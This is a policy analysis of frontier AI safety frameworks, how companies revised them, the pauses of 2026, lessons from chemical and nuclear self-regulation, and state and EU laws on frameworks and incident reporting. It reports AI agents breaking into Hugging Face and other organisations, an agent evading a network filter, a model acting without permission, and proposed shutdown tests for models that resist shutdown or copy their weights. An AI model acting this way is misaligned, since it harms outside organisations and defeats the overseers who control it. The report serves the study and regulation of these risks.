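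According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only if a model also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a task on its own for a long time. It added that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability.

The Midas Project interprets the safeguards as applying to any model with High capability in cybersecurity, while OpenAI interprets them as applying only if the model is also capable of autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex had High capability in cybersecurity, but OpenAI could not reliably test its autonomy. The company treated that ability as absent and so avoided the duty to apply the safeguards. If it did the same with every model, it would not have to apply them until someone invented a good test of autonomy. In August, by contrast, OpenAI strengthened the controls on Astra because it could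 not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

Two critics, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, examined the framework and concluded that its wording was not ambiguous. OpenAI knows best what it intended, but it also benefits from the narrower reading, and the public had only the text to rely on. Courts often interpret ambiguous contract terms against the party that drafted them, partly to discourage this kind of advantage. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the dispute before OpenAI released the model. The episode shows that OpenAI released a model under a contested reading of its own rule, but not that the model was dangerous or that the missing safeguards would have prevented any harm.

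Gallagher also describes a dispute with Google over whether a model update required new evaluations. In February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, users had access to a new frontier model for seven days before Google published its evaluations, but outsiders cannot confirm which model Deep Think was using.

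### Anthropic rewrites its promise to pause

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy openly, and its case is the best documented because it has kept the earlier versions online.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | How competitors could affect the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | It would pause training or delay release whenever the required safeguards were not ready | It could loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe |
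| 2.2, May 2025 | It could use equally strong interim safeguards, but would pause training of comparable or more capable models if security fell short | It could lower the required safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It would delay in two situations, both defined by what its competitors are doing | It would delay if it had a clear lead, or if every competitor at that level had strong protections that it did not yet match |

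In the first version, Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It set its safety levels without considering the effect of rivals' models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for its own models to do so.

Anthropic had moved a long way from that position before 2026. The second version of its policy widened the emergency exception, which by May 2025 was in a footnote about policy changes. There Anthropic reasoned that its own models would add little risk if a rival was already creating a serious one, so it might lower its safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. As GovAI observed, all of the old commitments were therefore conditional in principle, although many readers had thought the promise to pause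 was binding.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse as its own commitment. It moved the much stronger security needed to stop a state from stealing a model to its industry recommendations. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also promised a risk report every three to six months.

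Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy was the danger of pausing alone while less careful rivals carried on. It conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Another reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant abilities, since reaching a threshold could force a costly slowdown. He did not believe this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgements.

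Karnofsky identifies a real flaw in strict rules. If reaching a threshold means months of work for a company, staff interpreting an unclear test have a reason to conclude that the model falls just below the threshold. But this is also a reason to give the decision to an outside assessor, which would relieve the pressure on staff while keeping the consequence of reaching the threshold.

The timing also invites suspicion. Version 3.0 took effect 14 days after Anthropic's hesitant verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, and it dropped the threshold in question, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic kept a more demanding threshold, based on an AI system compressing two years of progress into one. Along with the old threshold, Anthropic dropped its promise to produce a formal argument that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels, and it now only recommends something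 similar to the industry. This sequence doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the rule to avoid triggering it, and its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 had already addressed some of the same issues.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many previous commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also thought a pause would warn the public more effectively than a risk report, because people would conclude that Anthropic considered the danger serious if it stopped work on a valuable model. They expected less reaction to a report that called the risk unacceptable but justified releasing the model anyway.

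Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the risk reports because these cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. But they thought the company could have promised more on its own without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing highly capable models. They added that Anthropic should also have been campaigning harder for regulation, by its own reasoning.

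Anthropic did not break its policy by changing it, because the first version allowed amendments with the board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust and with public notice. But a company has the strongest reason to amend a promise to pause when pausing would hurt it most, which is also when the promise matters most. A six-month delay before any weakening took effect would have helped, because Anthropic could not have used an amendment to avoid a threshold it was about to reach.

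Later changes were mixed. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but this is not a commitment that outsiders can hold it to. Later that month, it strengthened outside scrutiny by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of its risk reports.

### Pauses and a shelved model in 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work though no law required it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused deployment-directed reinforcement learning for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside cyber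 evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September, OpenAI announced that it was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model tended to act without permission.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. OpenAI gave up the planned product because of its own test results, less than a week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. However, customers dislike agents that exceed their instructions, so safety and commercial interest may have favored the same decision. The training pauses are weaker evidence because they lasted only weeks and followed incidents that harmed or alarmed outsiders, when the companies were under public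 and political scrutiny. They show that a developer may stop after its controls have visibly failed, but it is much less certain that one would stop for six months over a danger that had not yet caused any harm.

Outsiders could check very little of this.

| Company's claim | What anyone could check | What only someone with inside access could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training in August | That OpenAI announced it | Which training runs stopped and which continued |
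| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments | That Anthropic announced it | Which environments it classed as risky |
| OpenAI paused other work on its most capable models in September | That OpenAI announced it | Which models counted, and whether staff made exceptions |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | That customers could not use the model | Whether staff still used it, and the full reasons for the decision |

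A satellite image or an electricity bill might show that a data centre was busy, but not whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. An auditor checking the September pause would need records of what ran on the chips and a list of the models the pause covered. The cause of the pause was also unclear from outside. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, linked it to an agent that evaded a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

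OpenAI had said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Outsiders could not tell whether it had met that condition, because they could not measure its confidence. OpenAI also announced the restart 22 days after it happened, so a rival that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

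Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after a disaster. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The US industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, which required its members to adopt safety and environmental codes. At first, the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties for members that ignored the codes.

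In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the programme's members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the government. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that such a programme is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the shared reputation without doing the work. The association later required its members to obtain independent certification.

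The incentive to free-ride also applies to AI. A developer that signs a joint pledge gains some public trust whether or not it changes anything, and the White House commitments had no penalties either. But Responsible Care covered many companies that the public had never heard of, while journalists and rivals watch every release by the few frontier developers. King and Lenox also measured routine pollution, so their result is weak evidence about whether the programme prevented rare disasters like Bhopal, which are closer to the harms that safety frameworks address. They used a government record of emissions, and no comparable record exists for AI, so researchers could not run the same test on the Seoul commitments.

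American nuclear operators built a much stronger system. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which regularly sends teams of experienced staff, including some from other companies' plants, to inspect each reactor site. INPO grades the plants and shares the results with the industry's chief executives so they can compare their plants with others. The industry's mutual insurer has taken INPO's assessments into account when setting premiums, so a poor grade can cost money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can fine a plant or shut it down.

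The regulator's power mattered when peer pressure failed. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its owner did not correct the problems. In 1987, the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board to change its top management, and senior executives left. Nuclear safety improved over the following years, but the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is difficult to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused.

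AI developers could copy the peer inspections fairly quickly. Engineers from one laboratory would recognise weak monitoring at another, and all of them would suffer if a rival's model caused a catastrophe, just as one reactor accident threatened every operator. Competition is the main obstacle. In INPO's early years, most utilities served separate areas and lost no customers by sharing what they knew, whereas an inspector from Google would learn OpenAI's trade secrets. An inspection every year or two would also miss several models, because a developer may replace its best model within months, while a reactor runs for decades with much the same design.

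Insurance would be harder for the AI industry to copy. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry it, which gives the insurer leverage over every plant. Unless a law required frontier developers to insure against severe harms, a company facing a high premium could go without cover. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential so that staff will speak candidly. The American public can accept this secrecy more easily because the commission has its own inspectors at the reactors and can act on what they find.

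## Turning company practice into legal duties

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could order Peach Bottom to shut because its power came from Congress, not from a promise by the plant's owner. A legislature that wants similar authority over AI developers can turn what careful companies already do into law in three main ways. It can require companies to disclose their practices. It can impose a framework-compliance duty, which obliges each company to follow the safety framework it has published. Or it can set a baseline standard, a minimum that applies whatever a company has promised.

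### The same conduct under different laws

The hypothetical developer in earlier sections, here called Company A, promised its outside assessor at least 20 working days with each new model but gave only 8. Suppose Company B, a rival with an equally capable model, promised outside testing "as appropriate" and also gave 8 days.

| What the law requires | Company A (promised 20 days) | Company B (promised testing "as appropriate") |
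|---|---|---|
| Disclose how many days the assessor had | Complies if it reports 8 | Complies if it reports 8 |
| Follow your own published framework | In breach | Complies |
| State a number of days in your framework, and follow it | In breach | Complies if it wrote 8 or fewer |
| Give the assessor at least 15 days | In breach | In breach |

A disclosure law requires the least from the government, which does not have to know how much testing is enough. Customers, journalists and researchers can compare the two companies and put pressure on whichever does worse. But either company could cut its next test to one day and still comply with the law by reporting this accurately.

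The framework-compliance duty makes a company's promise enforceable, again without requiring the government to choose a number. This suits a field in which companies know more than the regulator. Under a baseline standard, officials have to choose a number, such as the 15 days, defend it and revise it when it turns out to be wrong.

A legislature could go further and require advance approval. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, in *All Initiatives*, describes a proposed ballot measure that would create a commission to review frontier developers' protection plans. The commission would certify companies every year against best practices it had identified, and in limited circumstances it could delay an expansion of a model's capabilities. Companies would need the state's agreement before acting, whereas a baseline standard lets them act first and answer for a breach later.

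### The incentive to promise less

Under the framework-compliance duty, only Company A has broken the law, although both companies' assessors had 8 days and the public got the same protection. This is partly fair, since people may have relied on A's promise and nobody could have relied on B's. But A's lawyers will conclude that the company should promise less.

Their advice would hold even for a company that means to keep its word. Suppose A promises 20 days of testing and aims to deliver them, but technical delays make it fall short on one release in ten. With four releases a year and a hypothetical penalty of $1 million per breach, that promise would cost A an expected $400,000 a year. If A promised only 10 days, still aimed for 20 and fell below 10 on one release in a hundred, the expected cost would be $40,000. A would save $360,000 a year by changing one number in its framework, without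 changing how it tests. The harm would come later, when a rival was about to release a model and A was free to cut its testing to 10 days.

xAI's release of a coding model that had failed the company's own honesty limit shows how this could work in practice. It came in August 2025, before any American framework-compliance duty was in force. Under such a duty, xAI might have had to defend its reading of the limit in court, while a developer that had never set one could have released the same model without a legal question. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, after California's law had taken effect, so the dispute over its "ambiguous" clause raised a question of law as well as one of good faith.

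A company can also divide its promises between two documents. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the Californian law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI likewise keeps its Frontier Governance Framework alongside the older Preparedness Framework. This lets a company experiment with an ambitious policy without risking a penalty each time it changes it. But the public may be reading that policy while the regulator enforces a less ambitious one.

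It is too early to tell how strong the incentive is. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause less than eight weeks after the Californian duty took effect. But it gave other reasons, chiefly its rivals' behaviour, and it already had the separate compliance document, so the timing is weak evidence that the law caused the change. Demanding public commitments may also attract large customers and prospective employees, which would counteract the incentive.

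### What a minimum-content rule repairs

Legislators can limit the incentive by listing what every framework has to contain. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, follow and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, internal governance, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

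Company B can no longer leave outside testing out of its framework, because omitting a listed subject is a breach. Readers can also compare companies subject by subject, which was difficult when each chose its own headings. But the law only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, and B could describe its approach as deciding case by case whether to use outside assessors.

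A stricter rule could require each framework to state the length of the test, who can block a release, and what happens if a result is unclear. B would then have to replace "as appropriate" with a number, perhaps five days. That would look worse beside A's 20 days than "as appropriate" does, so B might choose a higher number to avoid embarrassment. If it didn't, the rule would have made B's commitment specific but no more ambitious.

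The 15-day minimum keeps companies from promising too little, but they are still treated unequally above it. If both companies gave 16 days, A would still have broken its promise of 20 and B would still have complied. Legislators could stop enforcing promises above the minimum, but then nobody could rely on those promises. They could instead give companies a reason to exceed the minimum. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of a bill on AI auditors would have created two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and an advanced one for developers that substantially exceeded it. A company that met the advanced standard could show customers that it did more than the law required, which a rival with vaguer promises could not.

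### The duties in four laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act early in 2026 to follow the Californian text closely, and Illinois added the annual audits described earlier. The European Union's AI Act instead places general duties on developers and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
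|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework content | Ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, security and internal use | Close to California's list | Broadly similar to California's, with internal controls that an auditor assesses | Under the code: risk tiers, conditions for accepting risk, safeguards and named responsibilities |
| Publication | Framework online; transparency report with each new model | Much the same as California | Framework and other disclosures; summary and redacted copy of each audit | Full documents go to the EU's AI Office; the public gets summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk |
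| Changing or departing from the framework | Must follow it; must publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Much the same as California | Auditor describes material deviations | Under the code: yearly review, and a log of what changed and why |
| False statements and checks on accuracy | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance | Also prohibits false statements | Auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied | No incorrect or misleading answers to the European Commission's formal requests |
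| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 |

Connecticut chose a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, as Jonathan Tam notes in *United States*, an overview of the new requirements for businesses.

California requires a developer to publish a material change to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days, but lets it act on the new text before publishing. Suppose a company weakened its framework on 1 March, released a model under the weaker version on 10 March and published the change on 31 March. It would have met the deadline, but the public would have learned of the change three weeks after the release, unless the transparency report published with the model gave enough detail to reveal it sooner. A compulsory delay before weaker rules took effect, like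 the one suggested earlier for Anthropic's policy, would close this gap.

California's ban on misleading statements partly makes up for the weakness of the framework duty, because it also covers statements made outside the framework. Company B can promise very little in its framework, but it cannot tell customers that it tests every model thoroughly if it knows that it doesn't. The ban also covers statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, even if they appear only in a voluntary policy. But it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so punishing a false claim would often require internal records showing what the company knew.

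### How the European code works

A company can choose whether to sign the European code, but the duties behind it apply either way. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes them on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means models capable enough to do large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate each model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The act doesn't specify how many tests are enough or what security is adequate.

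Independent experts drafted the code to answer such questions, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer that signs the code writes a framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer examines at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It sets measurable risk tiers, decides in advance which levels of risk it will accept, and allows a margin for error. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it sends the AI Office a report on each model with the evidence for that conclusion.

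Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. The Commission can concentrate on whether the company has followed the code, and the company knows roughly what the Commission will look for. The company does not get immunity, because the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A company that doesn't sign the EU's code of practice, as Meta didn't, has to show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies with the AI Act. It can do this by comparing its measures with the code's and explaining each gap. The Commission has warned such companies to expect more requests for information, because it knows less about how they work.

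Company B could still refuse to sign the code and give its assessor 8 days, but it would have to explain to the Commission why that was enough time to evaluate that particular model. It could not just answer that it had never promised more. The same would apply if it signed the code and later withdrew. The White House accord, by contrast, created no legal duties that a company would still have to meet after leaving.

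Each signatory still proposes its own risk tiers and its own level of acceptable risk, so two companies could accept different risks from similar models until the AI Office objected. The system depends heavily on whether the office has the staff and the will to object. The Commission can revise the code without amending the act, so Europe can correct mistakes more easily than a legislature that writes each test into statute.

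### California's proposals of November 2026

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by California's Government Operations Agency, proposes adding baseline standards to SB 53. It is dated 16 November 2026, and Governor Newsom released it two days later. He had ordered the report on 18 September in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), after AI agents hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He asked the agency to consider placing evaluators inside the large developers, verifying the documents they publish, requiring a "kill switch" for their models, and widening the definition of a reportable incident. The state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts advised the agency.

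The report's recommendations create no duty for any company. On 4 December, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, pointed out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of them was law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, when they were due back. In a regular session, the state constitution normally bars the legislature from acting on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, so even a bill introduced on 7 December would have to wait until 7 January 2027. By then Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on legislation, should have taken office.

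**Baseline standards.** The state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, whereas SB 53 leaves most of their content to the companies. The governor's office describes these as rules for "all AI companies" in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but Wiblin's account limits them to large frontier developers. The difference would matter greatly to a start-up, so a bill would have to define which companies it covers. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would refer to national and international standards, so it would not have to invent every test itself.

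Licensed independent organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and assess each large developer continuously, from training to deployment. They would give the state their unredacted findings, whereas the Illinois attorney general receives a copy that the developer has edited. The state could withdraw a licence from a verifier that lacked independence or expertise.

Wiblin reports that under the Californian proposal, developers would have to prove that they complied. If a developer could not, a court could make proof of compliance a condition of further model development. In the hypothetical audit of Company A, the result for novices was inconclusive because the assessor had tested too few people. That gap would protect the company if a regulator had to prove a breach. Under the proposal, it would count against the company, giving it a reason to finish the trial.

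Newsom's order requires the agency to publish criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813, and to begin work on the register of auditors by 1 December 2027. He can speed up the agency's work, but he needs the legislature to require developers to hire verification organisations or auditors.

The agency also recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. This would raise money from the companies with the most computing power, but it would make every audit more expensive. Developers couldn't avoid the surcharge on compulsory audits, but it might discourage them from commissioning extra ones.

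**Wider incident reporting.** Companies would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if it hurt no one, and would have much less time to do so. SB 53 treats loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, though a separate category covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The agency would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may be the first people free to speak about a failure.

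Each developer would prepare a plan for shutting down its models in an emergency and have an independent evaluator check the plan. The tests would have to cover cases where a model resists shutdown, a model copies its weights elsewhere, or an outsider gains access to the controls.

The state could order a shutdown if a company failed to act on an imminent danger. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency, reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and then investigate what had happened.

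If a model were attacking outside systems through the internet, officials might order the company to cut the model's network access and leave other services running. Hospitals and businesses may depend on the same model, so a mistaken order to shut it down completely could do serious harm. No order can recall a model once the developer has published its weights or a thief has copied them, so planning and testing beforehand may matter more than the power to issue orders.

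The last group of proposals deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. Developers would report quarterly how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could cap that share.

Capping the share of its chips that a company can use for automated research does not limit the total number it uses. Under a 20% cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 for this research, and 40,000 if it doubled its stock. A competitor with a tenth of the chips would always be allowed a tenth as much. Legislators could set an absolute limit instead, but would have to revise it as chips improved. Either kind of limit needs a definition of AI research that companies cannot evade by relabelling their work, a risk Wiblin warns about. For example, an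 experiment to make a model write better code could count as product development or as research on its successor.

Even supporters describe the cap differently. The governor's office refers to a power to cap, while Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The cap is also the part most likely to be dropped from a bill. Wiblin noticed that Becerra, in welcoming the report, named standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but not the cap.

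The proposals cover only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or harm to children's mental health. According to CalMatters, the report's coauthors expect a system of accredited auditors to make those harms easier to test for later. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report moved the discussion of independent evaluation forward, but that statement does not endorse the shutdown power or the cap.

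A bill could take effect by three routes.

| Route | Votes needed | When the law would take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill passed in 2027 | Simple majority | January 2028 |
| Urgency bill | Two-thirds of each house | The day the governor signs it |
| Special session called by the governor | Simple majority | About three months after the session ends |

Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, but a few defections could defeat an urgency bill, and its supporters might have to weaken it to keep enough votes. Companies could also go to court. Wiblin expects them to argue that compulsory statements violate free speech, that California is regulating conduct outside its borders, and that immediate shutdowns deny them due process. The shutdown proposal may include a strict standard of evidence and prompt access to a judge partly because these would make the power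 easier to defend against the due process claim.

### Acting too early or too late

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The short history of safety frameworks supports his argument. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's first threshold for self-replicating models into law, companies might still be spending money on safeguards that Anthropic has since decided were unnecessary at that level. A testing rule written for single chatbots at that time could easily have failed to cover groups of agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

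A disclosure law avoids most of this danger, but it can also become outdated. SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was injured, so the attack did not fit the law's loss-of-control category, which the drafters had based on the accidents they could imagine in 2025.

Delay is the more serious problem for Bailey's position. If a company truthfully reports that 5% of attacks get past its safeguards against biological misuse, a pure disclosure law gives no official the power to make it strengthen them. Disclosure protects the public only if customers, investors or staff react strongly enough, and the record of the voluntary commitments doesn't suggest they reliably do. Newsom himself said that California's SB 53 "does a little, not enough". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, adds in *Why SB 53 Would be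 Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* defends disclosure on different grounds, while accepting that SB 53 is only a first step. It argues that legislators risk entrenching bad policies if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. It presents disclosure as a way out of this dilemma, because disclosure produces the evidence that better rules will need, while public bodies check what the companies claim. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024. His veto message, quoted in a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, objected to rules that were not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis"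 of AI systems.

Whether disclosure helps legislators write later rules depends on whether companies report comparable results. A legislature could not set a sensible limit using attack success rates measured over different numbers of attempts, even if every company reported honestly. SB 53 lets each company describe its own approach, so it may produce documents that nobody can compare. If legislators want evidence for later rules, they should require a few common measurements now, such as the number of attempts and the result with safeguards on and off.

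The evidence that changed Newsom's mind also came mostly from elsewhere. His September order cites agents that hacked companies and attempts to build biological weapons, but nothing from a published framework. A company's framework could not have disclosed an attack that the company had not noticed. This counts against relying on disclosure alone, but the Carnegie paper also calls for stronger evaluation and fuller incident reports, so its position is closer to the Californian agency's than the choice between "disclosure" and "standards" suggests.

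Collecting evidence first also takes time. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and an ordinary bill based on its first year of reports would take effect in January 2028. In those two years, a developer that released a new leading model every four months would release six. Wiblin, who supports regulation, argues that AI systems might be able to do nearly all the work of developing their successors by the summer of 2027, though this forecast is contested. If he is even roughly right, a bill on the ordinary timetable would come too late for the period he most wants to regulate. Legislators would lose much less by waiting for better evidence if his forecast is several years too early.

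Setting baselines now addresses the concern about delay if the law takes effect quickly, but it carries the greatest risk of entrenching poor practice. If a legislature set the minimum too low, for example at the level of the median framework in Stelling and colleagues' study, it would require nothing new of about half the companies, and the better ones might decide that meeting the minimum was enough. An overly precise standard would be just as harmful, because staff would work towards a number that no longer measured the danger.

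These risks are much smaller for some duties than for others. A tested shutdown plan, a named person who can stop a release, and full access for an outside assessor will probably still make sense when today's models are obsolete. Stelling and colleagues' scores support this distinction, since companies had far more good practice to copy on governance than on measuring risk. A numerical limit on how much a model may help a novice build a weapon would have a weaker basis, and companies should publish comparable results before a legislature sets one.

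If the danger seems too urgent to wait for those results, an agency could set a provisional limit that expires after 18 months unless the agency publishes evidence for renewing or changing it. A mistaken limit would then not stay in force by default. The expiry date would also give companies a reason to stall the review, so the law should keep the limit in force if a company caused the delay by withholding its results.

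## How regulators find out that a rule was broken

A fine deters a company only if the regulator has a real chance of discovering the breach. In the first section's example, a fine of 10 was too weak when the chance of detection was one in twenty. If the chance were one in five, the expected penalty would be 2, and both companies would do better by keeping to the standard.

Regulators can learn of breaches from companies' incident reports, from employees, from documents they demand, and from their own tests of a model. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of all four. According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents it was evaluating gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia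 de modelos avanzados* adds that Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the activity, and that OpenAI made its part public on 21 July.

### What companies must report, and how quickly

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define the term in almost identical words. The deadlines in the table come from the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the Illinois act and the EU's code of practice.

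| | When the clock starts | Usual deadline | If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Who receives the usual report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe it did | 72 hours | 24 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
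| Illinois | The developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | 72 hours | 24 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU code | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No separate deadline | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. City & State New York (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had first proposed California's 15-day deadline, with reporting required only once an incident had definitely happened. Legislative leaders negotiated a stricter version.

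Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2027 that a model has probably escaped its control and injured someone, and its investigators confirm this on 15 March. Its New York report is due on 4 March, but its California report isn't due until 30 March if the company treats 15 March as the date of discovery.

The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, and loss of control counts as one only when it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escaped its developer's control and began interfering with a hospital's systems, the developer might have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone until a patient was harmed, unless the model had also deceived the developer. The developer can send the urgent notice to any suitable authority, such as the police, so the Office of Emergency Services may not be the first to hear about the incident.

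The starting date for incident reports in Illinois is unclear. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that begin on 1 January 2028, but the Illinois General Assembly expressly set that date only for the framework and the audits.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to report disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and the other harms within fifteen.

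If the Hugging Face attack had been reportable everywhere and every law had been in force, the reporting periods would have started on 20 July at the latest. OpenAI's reports would have been due by 23 July in New York and Illinois, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July, so a shorter deadline would probably have made very little difference. Most of the delay came earlier, while OpenAI did not know what its agents had done.

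A victim can sometimes report an attack that the developer has not noticed. All three states let members of the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. But California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public, so it would have no duty to review the victim's report.

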